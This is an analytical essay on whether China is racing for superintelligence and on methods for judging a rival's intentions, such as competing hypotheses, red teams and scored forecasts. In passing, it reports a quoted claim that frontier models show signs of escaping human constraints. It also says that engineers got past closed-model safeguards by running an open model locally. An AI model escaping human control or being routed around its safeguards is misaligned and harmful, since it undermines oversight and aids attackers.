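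The United States might not accept inspection. In the 1990s Russia stalled inspections of its own biological sites by invoking its right to equal access, including by demanding to visit American military medical laboratories overseas. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi risks little by calling for cooperation until someone asks to inspect a Chinese data centre, and China would expect the same access to American ones.

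## What China's conduct on AI shows about its aims

Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation, but his government also decides where to spend money, which chips to allow and what to demand of Chinese companies. Three explanations could fit those decisions. China may be racing to superintelligence to dominate other countries. It may be competing for ordinary economic and military strength, with AI as one means among several. Or it may mainly be reacting to American pressure, in which case it would ease off if the pressure stopped. These motives can overlap, and ministers, writers for party journals and heads of start-ups may not share them.

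Evidence helps us choose between explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the others do. The table shows where the explanations predict different conduct.

| | Racing for dominance | Competing for strength | Reacting to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the effort began | When leaders decided superintelligence was decisive | Before American restrictions | After American restrictions |
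| Where scarce chips go | A few huge training projects | Industry, the armed forces and many developers | Replacing whatever America cut off |
| The best models | Kept secret | Released if that wins users | Released if that weakens American firms |
| If America eases its restrictions | China buys all the chips it can | Little changes | The effort slackens |

### Plans and money

China's government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Those controls therefore cannot have started China's effort, which is strong evidence that the effort is not only a reaction to the United States. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces the ambition back further, to a long habit of treating science as a means of development and state-building. For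 example, when Beijing opened a new subway line in 1984, a mural at one station celebrated papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder.

The current Five-Year Plan calls for "AI+", the spread of AI through the economy and public administration. *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), an essay on the plan in the party journal Hongqi Wengao, describes AI as a new "tool of production" and rejects the idea that it is a separate kind of mind. This is moderate evidence that China is competing for strength. The evidence is limited because a public plan would leave out a secret project, and the essay also mentions "extraordinary measures" and the state's ability to concentrate resources on key technologies.

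The same essay partly supports the idea that China is reacting. Its author, Yang Jianlei, admits that China still depends on others for its best training chips, and argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. He hopes that foreign restrictions and strong domestic demand will free China from the Western habit of adding ever more computing power. In 2024 Beijing created a third chip fund, worth about $47 billion. American controls probably made such spending more urgent, but China would need chips under any of the three explanations.

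### Computing capacity

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images and public documents that the site has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The images show that villages were cleared to make room for the data centres, so the site's lower capacity does not reflect a lack of interest.

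China is mainly short of good chips. Somala and Bye think export controls will probably keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Electricity is less of a constraint. Tian and Wen describe a power build-out, including a floating offshore wind platform, that could help China narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026).

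Chinese companies can also use more computing power than China's domestic data centres provide. ServerNews' *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026) reports that they rent foreign computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date, because in November the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, thinks the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine months.

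These figures are good evidence of China's capacity but weak evidence of its aims, because its data centres would be small whether it wanted to race and could not get the chips or had no wish to race. Its response to an offer of more chips is better evidence. In September 2025, after Washington had relaxed some of its limits, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A government that expected the next few years to be decisive would probably have taken the chips, so the order is fairly strong evidence against an all-out race at that time. It is also evidence against the view that China was simply reacting to American pressure, since China kept up its drive for self-reliance when the pressure eased, although officials may have expected the pressure to return.

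### Open models and the armed forces

Chinese companies give away models that a state seeking dominance would want to keep. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, points out that anyone can download and run Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. If the government thought such models would soon help build superintelligence, it would have good reason to stop their release. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government competing for strength would be three times as likely to allow these releases as one racing for dominance. Someone who had thought the two aims equally likely should then put the chance of competition for strength at 75 percent.

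The evidence is weaker if officials expect to close the models off later. Companies that are behind also gain more from openness than leaders do, because free models attract users who would otherwise pay an American competitor. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di borrows Mao's slogan about "encircling the cities from the countryside" to advise China on how to compete. He expects AI to disrupt the world economy at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, so a Chinese strategist can consider AI enormously important without treating it as a race to build one decisive machine.

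Sources disagree sharply about military use of China's AI models. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the consultant Paul Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". Anthropic has presented evidence that the armed forces use DeepSeek's models for drone swarms and cyberattacks. Both claims can be true, because if anyone can download a civilian company's model, the armed forces can use it without the company's help.

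This is strong evidence that Chinese leaders want military strength from AI as well as economic growth. It gives little indication of whether they seek dominance, are preparing for a war over Taiwan, or fear the United States, whose forces also use AI. Zhou cites foreign reports that US forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran.

### Rules and safety practice

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does in several respects. *Riding the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI* (Meng, 2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, lists rules for labelling AI-generated content and a planned mandatory safety standard for AI agents. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), which describes the United States as running sprints and China a marathon, adds that the Chinese government has pressed employers to slow job losses.

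A government in a desperate race would be reluctant to burden its companies, so these rules are evidence that China is competing for strength instead. The evidence is weak, because labelling a video is a small burden on a developer and does nothing to slow research on self-improving AI. The rules also reflect the party's concern for its own power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in September, and Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, introduces it by arguing that the party worries most about losing its hold on politics. Such a government has an obvious reason to dislike machines it can't control. But it could strictly police what chatbots write about Xi and still pay little attention to what AI systems do inside a laboratory.

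The charge of recklessness depends more on the conduct of Chinese laboratories. Few Chinese developers had published safety evaluations by 2025, and the DeepSeek model in the American test was far easier to misuse than its competitors. But American companies also differ on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. The American companies xAI and Meta scored clearly below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of the eight earned better than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

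The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score badly for secrecy as well as carelessness. Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse. People know about the Hugging Face attack partly because OpenAI described it, whereas a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory might never become public, so we should be cautious about counting incidents on either side.

Meng draws a different lesson from that attack. Hugging Face's engineers wanted to analyse the attackers' code, but safeguards on several closed models blocked their requests, so they ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Meng presents this as a benefit of open models, and in this case it was. But a model that will examine attack code for a defender may do the same for an attacker, which is the weakness seen in the American test of DeepSeek.

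The evidence shows that leading Chinese laboratories do less visible safety work than the three most careful American ones, and that their models have weaker protection against misuse. It does not establish that they would take a risk of losing control of AI that American companies would refuse, because American companies are taking that risk too.

### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay that warned about AI more strongly than most official Chinese writing. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

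jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collects reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The essay does not call for slowing down.

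The warning takes up one sentence in a long list that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water systems and poor countries' lack of computing power. Much of the rest argues for global institutions and against American export controls, so the warning also gives other countries a reason to accept Beijing's proposals. That is grounds for doubting how strongly the leadership feels about the danger, but not for dismissing the warning, because Beijing could have made the same diplomatic case without mentioning human survival.

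The party's journals had published mixed views on AI before that. In June, Yang had warned that "mythical" ideas about AI as a quasi-human agent could lead to strategic mistakes. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI was not the answer (*Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, 2026). Five days earlier, Qiushi Online's commentary *Let the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026) had summarized the official balance, in which AI development needs speed to avoid stagnation and stability to avoid recklessness.

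Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had similarly found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained linked to geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress. The November essay is moderate evidence that concern has kept growing and that party editors now allow writers to express it openly. It is weaker evidence that the party would give anything up to reduce the danger.

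The government's own statements are blander. When Trump began to call AI "super intelligence" in September, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply does not show whether Chinese officials expect superintelligence soon.

Company leaders are more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, "a very plain idea". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The news story it cites was only about AGI, but later that year Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence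 as the longer-term goal.

These statements are good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research, but weak evidence of a national bid for dominance. American companies have announced the same goals for commercial reasons, and a founder who needs investors has reason to sound bold. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they may be careless because they do not expect the danger, and an incident like OpenAI's could change their behaviour more than an American lead.

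Individual scientists disagree as well. In February 2026 China Daily published an interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety must come first with superintelligence. The newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own. The scholar Jiang Yuhao questions how useful current AI is. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises his argument that huge investment, especially in America, has brought few gains in efficiency outside the technology industry. Neither man speaks for the government, but China's censors evidently tolerate both alarm and scepticism, which we would not expect if Beijing had committed to a crash programme and wanted everyone behind it.

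Competition for economic and military strength best explains China's conduct on AI, and American pressure helps explain its urgency about chips. Rendall and colleagues are probably right that China is not yet bent on reaching superintelligence first. But China has never had enough chips for its restraint to be strong evidence of its aims. If it acquired enough and gathered most of them into one closed project, while telling Zhipu and DeepSeek to stop releasing their models, the case that it was racing for dominance would be much stronger.

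### What China wants beyond AI

A government with modest plans for AI could still have large ambitions and later find a use for superintelligence. David Kang, whose work on North Korea also found the threat exaggerated, examined China's wider aims with Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan in "What Does China Want?" (2025). They analysed some 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on phrases that alarmed Western analysts, such as "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West declining". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders care mostly about their borders, trade and staying in office. In their view, China's main territorial concerns, including Taiwan, are limited and have changed little over time.

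Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in The Long Game (2021). He used party documents and leaders' memoirs to argue that China has long had a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. In his account, China quietly tried to blunt American power after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, for example by buying mines, missiles and submarines that could keep the US Navy away. After the financial crisis of 2008, it began to build its own order in Asia, with aircraft carriers and new development banks. From about 2016, as Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump, it extended the effort to the rest of the world, partly by trying to lead in technologies such as AI.

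Both sets of evidence consist largely of Chinese statements. Kang, Wong and Chan give weight to China's assurance that it does not intend to replace the United States, but any government would say this whether or not it was true. Doshi relies more on what party leaders told each other, but a party can repeat things internally that its leaders do not believe, as the Soviet doctrine on winning a nuclear war showed. Hindsight can also make separate decisions look like a plan. A country whose economy had grown as fast as China's would probably have bought aircraft carriers and founded banks even without a strategy to displace anyone.

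Doshi's account is also consistent with fear as a motive. He says Chinese leaders turned against American power after nearly losing control of their capital and watching American weapons destroy an army equipped much like theirs. Even if he is right that China wants to displace the United States as the leading power, it may not want to subjugate other countries. The argument for racing assumes that it does, or that there is at least a good chance it does.

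China's conduct in the South China Sea is harder to reconcile with the argument made by Kang and his colleagues. China claims most of the sea, and it rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its claim to historic rights there had no legal basis. It had already turned reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands into artificial islands with runways. In September 2015, on the same visit to Washington as the hacking pledge, Xi said China did not intend to militarise them. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the islands. China said these were defensive.

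China's Nationalist government published a map of the South China Sea claim in 1947, two years before the Communists took power. The aim did not grow with China's strength, but its willingness to enforce the claim did, which gives some support to the worry that Chinese restraint elsewhere has depended on weakness. China has been careful about the means, as a government would be if it wanted more territory but weighed the risks of taking it. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near a disputed shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb, but they did not open fire on the forces of an American ally.

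Taiwan is the strongest evidence of expansionism in the sense used here. Chinese law keeps open the use of force, and China rehearses blockades, although Taiwan could not threaten China's survival on its own. Kang, Wong and Chan answer that other countries in the region have accepted that the island is Chinese. But many governments have acknowledged Beijing's position without endorsing it, and an invasion would be a conquest for the 23 million people who live there. Even so, China's unchanging desire for Taiwan does not show that it wants to rule countries it has never claimed, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

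AI could make Chinese conduct over Taiwan harder to interpret. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those American companies use. Triolo warns that if Beijing thought those companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Americans would almost certainly see this as proof of expansionism, even though Beijing would have acted when it did because it feared an American breakthrough.

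### How Chinese writers see the United States

American charges against China have close Chinese counterparts. Qing accuses "individual countries" of treating everything about AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. Qing blames this for the decline in trust between the great powers. Qing plainly means the United States, and accuses it of wanting to hold others down.

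Zhong argues that the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety, and is therefore very likely to let AI go "off the rails". He cites the Hugging Face attack as proof. This is better evidence than Amodei's prediction about Chinese projects, because the attack happened. But it was one company's accident during a test that deliberately lowered its model's safeguards, so it cannot show how a whole country behaves. Zhong also does not ask whether Chinese laboratories run similar tests.

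Zhou finds the United States inconsistent. He says the government is abandoning its hands-off policy and taking more control of AI for national security, yet fighting with its own companies, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Two months earlier, Zhong had described a government that leaves AI to the market, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou's account. Chinese readers could take almost any American action as support for one account or the other, just as Team B could explain both Soviet advances and Soviet restraint.

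None of these writers calls American leaders irrational. They say the United States is pursuing an advantage and taking risks, much as American advocates of racing say of China, but they add that it cannot settle on a policy. An essay from Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, is more even-handed. It says that experts from both countries repeatedly agree about the dangers at conferences, but the competition resumes afterwards.

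The complaint about reliability has some basis. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export rules, but the US government still restricted its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that meeting American conditions does not guarantee they will last. American officials drew a similar lesson about Beijing from the islands and the hacking pledge. According to Rapley, China's position on a slowdown is that Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to stop it, but China will not slow down for them. That position would make sense for a government planning to dominate the world, but also for one that was seven months behind and suspected that the proposed slowdown was a trick.

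## How to judge a rival better

China could refuse to slow down out of ambition or suspicion, so people's explanations will depend heavily on what they already believe about China. Researchers have found several habits that distort such beliefs and have tested some of the methods meant to correct them.

### Blaming character and excusing circumstances

People tend to explain what others do by their character, even when the situation would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph from the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) partly blames this bias for a mistake in Iraq. In 2003 the American occupation authority assumed that senior members of the Baath Party must be loyal to Saddam and purged them, which made a stable transition much harder. Abbe warns that Americans could misjudge Chinese soldiers in the same way, since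 some may join the Communist Party to advance their careers.

East Asians generally consider a wider range of causes than Americans do, according to Abbe, but this may not protect Chinese officials from the same error. In experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues, people who more strongly wanted a quick, definite answer relied more on the habits of their own culture. Americans attributed behaviour to the character of individuals, and Chinese participants to the character of groups. A state is a group, so a Chinese official in a hurry might well attribute American policy to American character.

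People usually judge their own side's motives more generously than a rival's. When Daniel Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea, most preferred de-escalation but thought Chinese citizens would rather escalate. Respondents who felt similar to Chinese people assumed they wanted the same things. Those who felt different relied on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. Neither group had much evidence, so someone who gives up mirror-imaging may replace it with a stereotype.

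Being ahead may make this worse. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, finds that feeling that their country is powerful leads people to see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American officials during the Cold War. If the finding applies to AI, a comfortable American lead might not make American officials less afraid of China.

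### What leaders and analysts look at

Leaders and intelligence agencies also pay attention to different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid experiences, especially meetings with the other side's leaders. Reagan's private meetings with Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet intentions. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's personal assurances until German troops marched into Prague in March 1939. He then wrote to his sister that he could not "feel safe with Hitler".

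Governments have misjudged rivals by inferring their intentions from their military strength. Britain's military chiefs judged when Germany would want a war mainly by when its forces would be ready for one. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence of those intentions. An analyst of Chinese AI would make the same mistake by assuming that China must be hiding chips because it is racing, then citing the hidden chips as proof that it is racing.

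Some officials kept their opinions of the Soviet Union even when its behaviour changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought it was expansionist after Gorbachev made major concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought it was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish who was right, so the study does not show whether personal impressions or weapons counts are the better guide. But it suggests that Trump's view of China will depend more on his meetings with Xi than on estimates of Huawei's output.

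Discussing the evidence in a group may not help much. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that make people more hawkish, such as discounting an offer because an opponent made it. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In a later experiment, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their estimate less when given new information.

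### When taking the other side's view backfires

A common piece of advice is to imagine how the situation looks to the opponent. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this advice in parallel surveys of the Chinese and American publics in 2016 and published the results in 2024. Respondents considered confrontations between the two countries in the South China Sea and around Hawaii. The researchers asked some respondents to consider the other side's view first.

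American and Chinese respondents both thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively, but Chinese respondents viewed their opponent more negatively. Thinking about the Chinese view made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, whereas thinking about the American view made Chinese respondents more inclined to respond to one by escalating. Chinese respondents tended to see such a step as weakness. People who already believe the other side is hostile will probably imagine hostile thoughts when asked to take its view.

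Other experiments also suggest the effect depends on the setting. In a game that students in Zhejiang played for money, taking a partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both people tried to understand the other's thinking reached peaceful outcomes more often, but pairs who felt more sympathy for each other reached them less often. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, which surveyed 6,292 people, found that prompts to consider other countries' views modestly raised support for international agreements, but only among people with weak party loyalties.

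In 2020 and 2023, Mark Bell and Kai Quek reminded people in both countries of facts that should make a security dilemma less severe, such as trade between the two countries, their nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear increases the other's. According to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, these reminders did not easily reduce the sense of threat.

These surveys polled ordinary citizens rather than the people who would decide what to do about AI. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences, so this limitation matters less than it might seem. The age of the 2016 surveys is a bigger problem. By 2024, 42 percent of Americans called China an enemy. Opinion has softened since, but Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese respondents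 did.

Landau-Wells points out in *Effort versus accuracy* that trying to understand someone is different from succeeding. Researchers can rarely check whether an official has read a foreign leader correctly, so they have little evidence that trying harder helps. Abbe recommends looking for information about the other side's view instead of imagining it, and wants more American officials to learn Chinese and study abroad.

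### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a technique for preventing analysts from noticing only what supports their first guess. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and all the relevant evidence, then marks in a table whether each item fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. American and British government manuals recommend the technique.

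*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of this method, known as ACH, on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day's training in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose it, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer.

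The technique has no step for base rates, which are how common each possibility is before one looks at the evidence. The Conda made up 30 percent of the population and the Acanda only 5 percent. The evidence made each about one and a half times as likely, raising their probabilities to 46 percent and 8 percent. Someone who looked only at the evidence would therefore have found the two tribes about equally likely. Three of the ACH analysts used the population figures, compared with 13 of the untrained ones.

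The training led the ACH group to pay more attention to which facts could distinguish between the tribes, and 15 of its 25 members checked whether their answer would survive a change of assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, and most broke ACH's central rule by counting evidence in favour as well as evidence against. The experiment was small and tested ACH as analysts use it in practice, so it doesn't rule out some benefit from stricter use.

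Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that people who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave probabilities that were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate than those of people who didn't use it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of doubtful reliability, like that used in real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for ACH.

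A simpler exercise, imagining how you would judge a piece of evidence if it pointed the other way, has a better record. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people who did this discounted unwelcome evidence less. Dhami and colleagues recommend that agencies consider such methods, and that they also consider calculating explicitly how each piece of evidence should change a probability.

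### Red teams

A red team is a group asked to think like an organisation's opponent or to attack the organisation's plans. Until 2020 the US Army taught red teaming at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. In one exercise, officers wrote down how they saw themselves, how they saw the opponent, how the opponent saw them, and how the opponent saw itself. Comparing the answers makes mirror-imaging easy to spot, because each side typically calls itself benevolent and the other untrustworthy.

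Few researchers have tested whether red teams make judgements more accurate. Kertzer's experiments give some reason for doubt, since bringing different people together in groups did not reduce their biases. Team B was in effect a red team, and its organisers had chosen people who already agreed with one another. A red team can still find weaknesses for others to check, such as an assumption with no evidence behind it, but its own account of the opponent needs the same scrutiny as the one it criticises.

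### Keeping score

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30 percent. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Giving a number would have prevented the misunderstanding and let someone check later how good the planners' estimates usually were.

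Canada's government has kept records of its intelligence analysts' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, but they were too cautious. When they said 75 percent, for example, about 90 percent would have been more accurate. Adjusting the numbers removed most of this error.

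A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar accuracy in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", and no sign that easy questions were the main reason the analysts did well. But neither study shows that using numbers or scoring the forecasts made the analysts accurate, because there was no comparison group and the analysts were also specialists whose managers reviewed and challenged their work.

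Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on what helps. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others. Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they were open-minded, knew more about politics, had training in probabilistic reasoning, or worked in teams that shared information and explained their reasons. So teams can help when they have a clear question and will eventually learn the answer.

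It is less clear which way of collecting forecasts is best. One comparison suggested that a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies was more accurate than their written reports. The researchers got numbers from the reports by asking readers to estimate the probabilities the text implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The readers' own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's.

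The Canadian study did not score conditional forecasts or explanations, and the most important claims in the debate about racing are of these two kinds. Of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports, 15 percent were conditional and 25 percent explained why something had happened. "China would accelerate if the United States slowed down" is a conditional forecast, and "China is building data centres because it wants to dominate others" is an explanation. Good scores on ordinary forecasts are a reason to take an analyst's conditional forecasts and explanations seriously, but they don't show that the analyst is equally good at those.

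### Two models of Saddam

In *Deterring or Coercing Opponents in Crisis* (1991), Paul Davis and John Arquilla of the RAND Corporation proposed writing down at least two models of an opponent instead of relying on a single best guess. For each model, the analyst lists the opponent's options and estimates what the opponent would see as the most likely, best and worst result of each. The analyst then asks which option a leader with that view of the risks would choose.

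The method produced two models of Saddam. One described a pragmatic opportunist who sought gains step by step, and the other described a more ambitious and frustrated man who was readier to gamble. In July 1990, the pragmatist might have threatened Kuwait to get money and perhaps taken a little territory. The gambler might have seen seizing the whole country as the way out of a worsening position.

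Keeping the less likely model can greatly change a forecast. Suppose analysts had thought the pragmatic model 75 percent likely and the gambling model 25 percent likely, and that the chance of a full invasion was 5 percent under the first and 70 percent under the second. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The overall chance of invasion would have been about 21 percent. Analysts who reported only their favoured model's forecast would have said 5 percent, which would have given little reason to prepare.

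Planners who use two models also don't have to settle what the opponent is like before they act. They can look for a policy that works tolerably well in either case. This matters most when the models imply different policies, as Glaser (2024) argues in *Fear Factor* that they do for greedy and insecure states.

Davis and Arquilla's example does not prove that the method predicts well. They built the models after Saddam had invaded Kuwait, and it is much easier to write a model that fits a known event than one that predicts a future event.

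### Seven standards

The cases and experiments suggest the following standards for anyone who makes a claim about a rival.

| Standard | Support |
|---|---|
| State the rival's goals, beliefs and constraints separately | Many historical errors came from confusing them; no controlled test |
| Keep at least two models | Experiments on considering the opposite; Davis and Arquilla's example, built after the event |
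| Say what would count against each model | Follows from logic; in the ACH trial, more attention to telling evidence did not improve accuracy |
| Give probabilities | Tournament evidence that training in probabilistic reasoning goes with accuracy |
| Date predictions and score them | Canadian records show that scoring is practical and reveals correctable errors |
| Apply the same test to one's own side | A reasonable proposal; the related evidence on perspective-taking is mixed |
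| Check how far the policy depends on the model | A reasonable proposal that needs only arithmetic; untested |

The standards on probabilities and scoring have the best support, but most of that evidence comes from questions whose answers became clear within about a year. Nobody has tested all seven standards together on a dispute like the one over Chinese AI.

### If the United States slowed down

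The claim that China would accelerate if the United States slowed down appears in almost every argument for racing, usually in a form too vague to test. One testable version is that if leading American companies stopped training larger models for six months and let outsiders verify this, China would put at least 50 percent more computing power into its largest training runs than expected from its previous growth.

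If the United States slowed down, its lead would shrink even if China carried on as before, so a shrinking lead would not show that China had accelerated. The quality of Chinese models would also be a poor measure of China's effort. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so their progress might slow even as their effort increased.

The three explanations of China's conduct from the previous section can serve as models.

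| | Seeks dominance | Competes for strength | Seeks security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Power over other countries | Wealth and military strength | Safety from American domination |
| Belief about superintelligence | It would be decisive | It is distant or uncertain | It would be decisive, and America might use it |
| Main constraint | Chips | Chips, and demand from industry | Chips, and doubt that the slowdown is real |
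| Likely response | Gathers chips into a few closed projects | Goes on spreading AI through the economy | Keeps going until it can check the slowdown, then eases off |
| Evidence against the model | China opens its largest projects to inspectors while it is catching up | China takes chips from industry for one huge training run | China speeds up after confirming that American companies have stopped |

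Suppose an analyst gives these models probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent, and puts the chance of acceleration at 80 percent under the first, 30 percent under the second and 40 percent under the third. The overall chance of acceleration is then 43 percent. A more suspicious analyst, who gave the models 50, 30 and 20 percent, would get 57 percent. The two analysts disagree sharply about China's character but much less about what it would do, because even a China that only wanted safety might use the time to catch up.

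For the same reason, acceleration would reveal less about China's aims than many people assume. A better test would be to offer inspections of both countries' largest data centres. Suppose the chance that China would refuse is 90 percent if it seeks dominance, 50 percent if it competes for strength and 30 percent if it seeks security. Even a frightened government might refuse because it worries about spies. The table shows how the first analyst should respond, assuming acceleration does not change those chances.

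| | Seeks dominance | Competes for strength | Seeks security |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| China accelerates | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| It accelerates and refuses inspections | 56% | 29% | 14% |
| It accelerates but accepts inspections | 9% | 43% | 48% |

An analyst who disagreed with any of these numbers would have to say which one and why. A few historical cases can serve as a starting point, though there are too few for a base rate. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own in 1969. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from American forces, and Gorbachev announced similar steps within two weeks. The Soviet state was falling apart, and its leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of its warheads. Chinese leaders who feared losing control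 of AI might also have their own reasons to follow an American slowdown.

How the United States slowed down would also affect the result. In laboratory experiments, Yoder and Haynes found that reassuring gestures work, but less well than theory predicts, and that their effect depends on how much trust already existed. In separate experiments, Quek found that people who gave something up to send a signal overestimated its influence on the other side. American officials would therefore probably overestimate how much their slowdown reassured Beijing.

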